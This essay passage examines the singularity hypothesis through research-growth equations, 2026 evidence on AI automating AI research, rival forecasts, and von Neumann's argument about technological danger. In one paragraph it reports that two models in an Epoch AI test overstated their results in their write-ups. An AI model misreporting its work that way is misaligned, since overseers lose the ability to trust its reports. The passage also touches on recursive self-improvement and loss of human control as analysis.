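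Thorstad objects that the effort did not stay constant, given the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, and that intelligence does not double whenever hardware does. Bostrom also suggests specific ways in which progress could become easy. Engineers might quickly simplify the first simulated brain, let a machine absorb the Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would be enough to produce superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's other suggestions, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence in one leap, restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

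He is right that Bostrom misread the history. But the correct history is less damaging to the idea of an explosion than he suggests, as the equations in Ord's paper show.

### How machine researchers change the growth exponent

Ord takes a standard model of research from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this application, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work or lose time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with his fishing pond. With a fixed number of researchers, A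 has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential.

Suppose machines now do all the research. If C is the computing power available, the amount of labour is C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much work. Replacing L with CA gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the basic growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1, which happens whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone do not determine whether growth is hyperbolic.

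Moore's law gives a rough estimate of β relative to λ. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. In Jones's model, growth stays steady only if L^λ rises in step with A^β, so β must have been about a fifth of λ. Each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more research than the one before. If machine researchers had done the work, and their numbers had doubled whenever transistor counts did, the available effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

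So the eighteenfold fall that Thorstad cites is compatible with hyperbolic growth but does not make it likely, because chip-making also needs factories, experiments and money, which would not multiply along with the machine researchers. The figures for AI software may also be quite different.

Ord adds that this model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of machine researchers grows very quickly but none has to become cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work on their own intelligence. The reader who answered Thorstad similarly argues that a vast increase in the amount of intellectual work would matter a great deal however clever each machine was.

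### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA^r, anything faster than exponential is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a side effect of using a power of A. He replaces it with a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at each level of A. At speed f(A), a small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date at which the curve becomes infinite:

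t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive, the curve reaches infinity in finite time if and only if this sum is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the sum is 1, so the curve becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, and reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings, so the sum is infinite.

The equation dA/dt = A log A lies between these two. Its doubling times keep shrinking, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve. But they shrink so slowly that they still add up to infinity. The solution is:

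A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. An exponential curve that starts at 2 and grows as e^t reaches only 109 after four units. But A is still finite at every date.

This equation could describe a real research effort. Suppose A is the number of machine researchers, and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of A because they benefit a little from one another's discoveries. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Ord found that Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the equation is a narrow case among models of this kind. Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce an infinite result in finite time, and a modest rise in the difficulty of finding ideas would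 bring growth below exponential.

### Why generation time matters

The case is no longer narrow once the model accounts for how long improvements take. The equations above treat self-improvement as continuous, but a machine has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. It might be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a new method of making chips.

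If the generation time is fixed, the curve can't have a vertical asymptote, a date at which it reaches infinity. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in every round. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes six months, this takes two and a half years, which is very fast, but A is still finite. The continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity by the end of the first round.

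An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. If researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are over within four years. Slower shrinkage is not enough. If the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have passed.

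Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements do not. If the total time is finite, adding a single unit to A in each generation is enough. If it is infinite, no improvement per generation is large enough, so an asymptote depends mainly on how quickly the generations get shorter.

He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero, because some steps in research will always take a minimum amount of time. In the explosion he suggests instead, AI ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then speeds up as machines take over and the generation time shrinks. Once the generation time cannot shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than at first, and it finally levels off as the machines approach some limit.

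People who use hyperbolic models expect them to break down before the asymptote, when algorithms, chips, training data or energy limit progress. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real machine would reach infinity.

So the mathematics makes a literal singularity less likely but does little to weaken the threshold claim. Growth could remain finite and still be fast enough to overturn people's ways of living and predicting. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the recent criticism by philosophers, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

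Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule one out. For example, a measure of AI ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might look hyperbolic, but it would stay finite for ever if the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points. Thorstad criticises Chalmers for using one point on a curve to predict the rest, and this criticism therefore applies to pessimistic forecasts too.

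### The evidence of late 2026

Researchers can at least measure whether the loop has started. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a new training method without help. The researchers chose a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then tested whether models that had never seen it could discover a technique of their own that improved performance as much. Each model could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time.

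OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent. The test is good evidence that the first two models could not match this piece of human research by themselves. But it covered only one method, so it cannot show how they would do across AI research as a whole, or how much they speed up the work of people who supply the ideas.

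GPT-5.6 Sol is much more impressive when it can use known methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that it carried out the later stages of another model's training by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. The Decoder also reports Anthropic's statement in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, stresses that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both accounts can be true if the few decisions left to people are the most important ones. Human judgement would then limit the speed of research, and how much research could accelerate would depend on how long that limit lasted.

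METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the speed-up directly at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

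This is the best evidence so far that the loop is contributing to progress, because METR looked at how fast the models improved and not only at how productive the staff felt. But the doubling of speed could be a one-time step up to a faster exponential, so it does not show that the speed will double again. The absence of bottlenecks at twice the old pace is also weak evidence that there would be none at ten times the pace, since the slowest parts of a process matter more as everything else speeds up.

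Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast is an extrapolation from measurements like METR's and not independent support for them.

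Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects this to take longer. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. AI Futures gives a similar outcome a higher chance, even though its deadline is a year earlier.

The two forecasts show how far apart informed people remain after seeing much the same results, but neither is evidence about how self-improvement works. Even Erdil's 20% is a large probability for such an event within about two years. If AI still cannot replace the best researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed its development, the AI Futures Project's central prediction will have failed, while Erdil's median date will still be more than a decade away.

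## What would be different after the threshold, and is "threshold" the right word?

A forecast that the singularity will arrive in 2027 or 2040 means little unless people could tell afterwards whether it had come true. Ulam's phrase about human affairs "as we know them" is too vague to check, and so is the common paraphrase that technology will become the dominant force in history. Both become clearer if we ask who does the research, who makes the decisions, how quickly institutions have to react, and whether people can still reverse a change they regret.

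Research is the easiest of these to observe. If a laboratory lost its AI systems today, it would slow down, but if it lost its people, it would soon have no direction. After the threshold, losing the people would hardly matter. Decisions are harder to observe, because someone can keep a title after losing the power that went with it. A minister who reads a machine's advice and sometimes rejects it is still deciding. But if ministers who reject it nearly always do worse, they will stop rejecting it, and their approval will become a formality.

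Institutions need time to react, even in an emergency. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. One possible reason is that it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A society can tolerate such a delay when decisions this large are rare, but not if one comes up every week.

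Ordinary technologies can also make a change difficult to reverse. In 1846 the British Parliament ended a dispute between railway companies by fixing a standard track width. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the case to show how a single decision can set the course of a whole industry. A later Parliament could still have ordered new track, at great expense, whereas after the threshold there might be nobody left with the power to give such an order.

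These changes don't have to happen together. Machines could do nearly all the research while people still made every important decision, and a government could use existing technology to entrench a bad policy.

### A century in a decade

Moorhouse and the philosopher MacAskill ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in ten years. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and the others would have taken a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

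If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still think no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its real pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government elected for four years would have to deal with 40 years' worth of inventions. If thoughts, meetings and elections also ran ten times faster, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time.

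They think such a decade is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers, provided that countries don't agree to slow down. Their calculation uses the same kind of research equation as Ord's model of machine researchers, but applies it to technology as a whole:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

A now stands for technology in general, and the left-hand side is its yearly growth rate. The other symbols mean the same as in Ord's version. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, following earlier work by economists. Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. Steady growth again requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

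To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years this comes to:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

So research effort has to rise about 600-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research effort is growing about 25-fold a year. In their cautious scenario, once AI matches human researchers, its effort grows only fivefold a year, which still multiplies it by almost ten million over the decade. Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they put the required increase at only 10,000-fold.

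This apparently comfortable margin depends on λ staying the same however many researchers there are. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative that they credit to Phil Trammell. Some research tasks are easy to share out and others have to wait for earlier results, so a growing workforce would run out of tasks to share. Progress would then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would speed up progress about 13 times, and the figure could fall below ten as ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". Their conclusion therefore depends on how much research has to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured for a workforce millions of times larger than today's.

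They also argue that average progress could reach a century's worth even if some fields made none, because mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up the difference. But they acknowledge that an industry that improves quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, much as Nordhaus found in consumer spending. Someone waiting for a cancer drug might see far less than a century of progress.

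### Why less time matters

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this decade to bring a series of "grand challenges". They define one as a development where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible civilisation. Their list includes new weapons and loss of control over AI, but also questions that now sound remote. If AI systems turn out to have moral standing, they should perhaps have political representation. But if every copy had a vote, most power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. People would also have to decide who may claim the resources of the Moon and the asteroids, where the first country or company to arrive might gain a permanent lead.

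People have usually dealt with such problems by trial and error, often over several decades. A tenfold acceleration leaves time for far fewer attempts. Some solutions also work only if people adopt them early. For example, neither the United States nor China currently knows which of them will build superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that follows to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree to share it now, whereas the winner would have no reason to agree afterward.

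MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers would solve many problems, such as finding new drugs, faster than people could. But a group of people could use a weaker AI to seize power before those advisers existed, and the group would then control the superintelligence when it arrived. They also expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to limit how quickly leaders could act on good advice. They argue that fast progress would bring distinctive problems and that people should begin preparing for them now, but they don't claim that it would be worse than slow progress overall.

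### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow institutions to limit how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. In their view, a new capability changes little until people put it to use, and that takes time.

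Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and working practices change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are enormous and obvious.

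They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, and they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. News of a better model is therefore weak evidence against their view, which should be judged by what people do with the models.

When asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like the world of 2025. In daily life this has held up fairly well so far. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), reports remarks to a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think skilled teams with simple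 tools already get almost everything they can out of the available data, whereas in chess a computer can win by calculating more. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recounts Scott Alexander's reply that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no particular reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that biology does not fix human ability, because people improve as their tools do.

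Narayanan has also become more cautious in his claims about self-improving AI. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's design does not remove the obstacles outside it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. But an intelligence explosion would be a discontinuity of this kind, so the framework no longer rules out the event that most believers in a threshold have in mind.

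In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe the prediction of a compressed century as technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle to its effects. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores institutions, but less fair to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who worry about the compressed century because institutions are slow.

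Both pairs may be right about different uses of AI. A hospital can't benefit from a new diagnostic system until it has bought the system, trained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. A criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers without doing any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption, and they put their hopes in stronger defences instead. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but not on security.

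Critics have also objected to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that would not make it like earlier technologies. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, adds that "normal" is the wrong word if steady progress leads within decades to machines that can replace people in most kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They decline to describe what comes after the world they foresee, which they compare to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

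Gradual change can still divide history in two, so the dispute over speed does little to settle whether "threshold" is the right word. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and no single day separates the world before it from the world after, yet a farm labourer of 1750 would not have recognised the life of a factory worker's family in 1900. Slower change does, however, give people much longer to adapt.

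### Resistance, and a threshold made by people

Some forecasters leave society out of their models. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, cites a recent model in which AI reaches the singularity by improving itself. The model explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. He mainly criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand the economy, culture and government over to AI until they can no longer take them back. He objects that the people in these scenarios hardly resist.

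Workers often resisted new technology in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for limits on its use. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ. He therefore predicts a future that branches, with conflict and sudden reversals, rather than a smooth transition.

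His cases are stronger evidence that people fight over new technology than that they can control it. As he admits, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Resistance could change who benefits from AI, or how soon, without preventing a threshold.

Jedlička's most original idea is that the expectation of a singularity could itself cause an upheaval. He calls this a "social singularity", in which people become so convinced that the technological threshold is near that their reaction changes how companies develop AI or how governments control it. For example, voters who believed that machines were about to take their jobs might elect a government that closed the data centres. There would then be a real divide between before and after, even if the machines could never have done the work, and the prediction of a technological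 singularity would have kept itself from coming true.

### A story that may serve its tellers

Predicting the singularity can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini note that Vinge's 1993 paper included human competition among the causes of the singularity, because superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. A company that believes this has a reason to race, which gives its rivals a reason to race too. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. This belief also suits people already building the technology, since nobody can blame them for building it if it would have been built anyway.

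Fisher and Severini suspect that this belief has also shaped evidence that looks neutral. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* avoided Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and the response rate in the more recent survey was only 31%. People who already took human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to answer, so their estimates may reflect the same arguments that Bostrom had avoided.

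None of this shows that the prediction is false, since people can benefit from making predictions that turn out to be true. Fisher and Severini say they don't aim to delegitimise the belief that AI will transform society. Accusations of self-interest also come from every side. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses some of those who warn about AI as company bosses hoping for rules that would keep out competitors. The sceptics' methods haven't been more reliable either. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted a levelling-off curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to stop at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

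The criticism does undermine testimony. If the only evidence for a coming threshold is that the head of an AI company says so, it matters a great deal that the company is raising money, but this matters much less when anyone can check the result. The criticism is also strongest against the word "inevitable", and people can predict a threshold without calling it inevitable. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, for instance, applies only if countries keep building more powerful AI without agreeing to slow down.

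### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for a threshold, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who profits from it. In July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, which concerns when a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another such transformation. According to Fortune (2026), the result had been verified by the next morning in London. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard called it "a great time to be alive", and by lunch the result was all his colleagues at Imperial College could talk about.

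OpenAI's Astra model solved ten long-standing problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's usual prices, but that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten solutions are real either way, but without that number nobody outside the company can work out the model's success rate.

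The pace of change is also striking. Fortune notes that models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in mid-2025. A year later, a model had settled a conjecture that professional mathematicians had failed to resolve for 87 years.

Expert opinion has moved quickly too. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026), written by a postdoc in Madrid who volunteers for a group that campaigns to pause AI, recalls that only seven weeks earlier mathematicians were saying AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. A winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, then left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award.

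Mathematics has come close to a threshold or crossed it by the first of the four signs, who does the research. The other signs are much weaker. People at OpenAI still chose the ten problems, and universities can still decide whom to hire and what to teach. Mathematics is also unusually open to this kind of change because it needs no laboratory, a computer can check many of the proofs, and a theorem counts as soon as its proof passes the check, with no customer needed to adopt it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected progress to speed up most in such subjects.

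### Work that someone has to use

A new software ability can take time to have an effect when it depends on people adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The ability was already available, but the way the product offered it had held back its use.

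Faster programming can run into a similar delay. Suppose AI lets a company's programmers write three times as much code, but the people who review, test and release it can handle only 50% more than before. The company can then release at most 50% more software, and its customers may ignore some of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the largest gains at the start of the process and the smallest where other people have to use the result.

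Other kinds of research have also changed less than mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

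The difference in tasks probably explains why models have these weaknesses yet have solved mathematical problems that had been stuck for a decade or more. A model working on a theorem can check whether its argument holds and try again if it doesn't. It has no similar way to check whether a report has picked out the right findings, so a person has to judge. Epoch's test covers the work of one organisation, whose staff set the standard themselves, and an average of 82% is not far from acceptable. But an employee still has to find the faults in work that falls slightly short, and the time this takes limits how much the employer can hand over.

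"Threshold" therefore suits mathematics better than society. Mathematicians can date the change in their field to within about a year, whereas most software users could not name a date when anything changed for them. If this pattern continues, different kinds of work will change years apart, starting with those where machines can check their own results and nobody else has to act on the results. A single threshold for all human affairs would require something that affects every field at once. The most likely candidate is people losing the power to overrule machines or reverse what they have done, and nothing in mathematics or software has yet taken that power away.

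## Why would more powerful technology bring more danger?

While a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann made one of the earliest full arguments that more powerful technology brings more danger. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) assumed only that technology would keep growing while the Earth stayed the same size.

### Von Neumann's argument

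The Industrial Revolution gave people cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communication. Von Neumann thought faster machines mostly enlarged the area that people's activities affected, rather than saving time. People still took about as long as before to react, change their habits and reach decisions. A merchant who could now send goods by rail, for example, traded with more distant towns instead of finishing work sooner.

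From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial countries had room for this growth. They expanded into new territory and joined into larger political units, which absorbed the strains that technology produced. But von Neumann thought technology had nearly reached the limits set by the earth's size. He saw the first signs of this in war. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. Only Russia was large enough, and better aircraft and nuclear weapons then made it too small as well. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

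Von Neumann also thought that nobody could keep the useful parts of technology and discard the harmful ones. Anyone who understood the atmosphere well enough to weaken hurricanes could also use the weather as a weapon. The more useful a technique was, the more it could destabilise the world. He therefore considered the danger "intrinsic" to technological power itself, rather than the result of one particularly destructive invention.

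This last claim is stronger than the rest of the essay supports. Von Neumann opened by calling the world "undersized and underorganized", and he attributed the crisis to how technology relates to geography and politics. People can't enlarge the earth, but they can organise it better, which would make the same technology less dangerous. His argument shows that danger grows if technology becomes more powerful while institutions stay as they are, but not that institutions can't change.

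### Bans, and what he thought would work instead

Von Neumann dismissed the idea of banning particular technologies. The branches of science depend on one another so closely that blocking one for good would mean stopping them all. Governments that tried to keep military research secret succeeded for perhaps five years, which can be long enough for secrecy to be useful but is too short for a ban to work. Whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage over those who kept it, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. But countries that could agree on an authority strong enough to do that would already have settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. He thought an industrial civilisation would accept such limits only after the disaster had happened.

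Events have proved von Neumann partly wrong. *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired article by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy (2000), points to the treaties of 1972 and 1993 that ban biological and chemical weapons. Joy wrote that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally because other countries and terrorists could easily copy them. Neither treaty needed a world government, and neither ended research in biology or chemistry. However, the Soviet Union signed the first treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which is the kind of cheating von Neumann expected. He was also writing about bans on invention itself, whereas the treaties ban weapons. Joy wanted to go that far, by giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical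 guidelines and oversight instead.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to end it, because the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted barely twenty years. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and new political institutions, which he did not try to describe. His main reason for hope was that humanity had come through similar tests before. This is an odd reason, because he had just argued that earlier generations came through by expanding into new territory, and that none was left.

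### How his expectations for 1980 turned out

In 1955 John von Neumann correctly predicted the growth of automation and the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1980 computers were common in industry, government and science. France and China had joined the three nuclear powers of 1955, and India had tested a nuclear device. But he was far too hopeful about energy, which he thought might be as free as air within a few decades. In 1980 nuclear plants produced less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and the price of oil had recently more than doubled.

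He also expected people to start intervening in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine, and he feared that this would make the nuclear problem look simple. The actual interventions were modest. American aircraft seeded clouds over North Vietnamese supply routes between 1967 and 1972, with doubtful results, and a treaty against using the weather as a weapon came into force in 1978. He was more accurate about unintended change, noting that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

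He wrote that conditions like those of 1955 would normally have led to war, but he declined to predict whether they would by 1980. Although the superpowers did not fight each other directly, this counts only slightly against his argument because he gave no odds. The failure of climate control weakens it more, because climate control was his main example of a danger even worse than nuclear war.

### Five ways for danger to grow

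The growing danger of technology could come from at least five sources: greater maximum harm, cheaper access, wider reach, less time to correct mistakes, and competition that puts the cautious at a disadvantage. Writers after von Neumann have often treated the growing danger as a single trend.

The first atomic test, in 1945, shows how much the maximum harm had grown. Physicists worried beforehand that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, a risk nobody had needed to calculate for an earlier weapon. According to Joy, a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller later ruled it out entirely. Joy was even more worried about technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses and the tiny machines that some engineers hoped to build. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that doubles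 every day becomes a billion copies in a month.

Very large harms can matter even when they are very unlikely, but this reasoning is easy to abuse. *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, noted that Rees thought runaway nanomachines a remote possibility and justified attention to them with a form of Pascal's wager. By that argument, even a tiny chance deserves attention if it might kill everyone. But how bad a disaster would be is not evidence that it can happen. Joy thought the key breakthrough for such machines was quite likely within twenty years, and after twenty-six nobody has built one.

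Access concerns how many people could cause a given amount of harm. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require neither, so that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use them. He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

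Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined millions of people with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine. One person's irrational act, or even one mistake, could then kill everyone. But he suspected that the world would never reach this extreme, just as nobody can build a very tall house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. If people knew that such attacks would keep happening and nobody could prevent them, society might decay.

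In his best-known estimate, quoted by the South China Morning Post, Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. He explained in a lecture published by the New Statesman (2014) that he had not expected people to wipe themselves out, only that they would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks, though many readers take the estimate as a forecast of extinction. Rees also bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties in an event starting by the end of 2020. UnHerd reported that the bet remained unsettled after the deadline.

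When a technology has wider reach, the effects of one act or mistake spread further. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. The same mistake would have done little damage when organisations ran separate systems. Von Neumann was thinking of physical effects, such as a change to the Arctic that altered the weather elsewhere, but effects also spread through shared software.

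People may also have less time to correct mistakes. A bomber of the early 1950s needed hours to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, whereas a missile of the 1960s needed about half an hour. In his talk "Defense in Atomic War", von Neumann warned that defenders would need an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks and would have to use it almost at the instant the trick occurred. His claim that faster machines mainly widen the area affected is true while people set the pace, but machines that act without waiting for people also leave less time.

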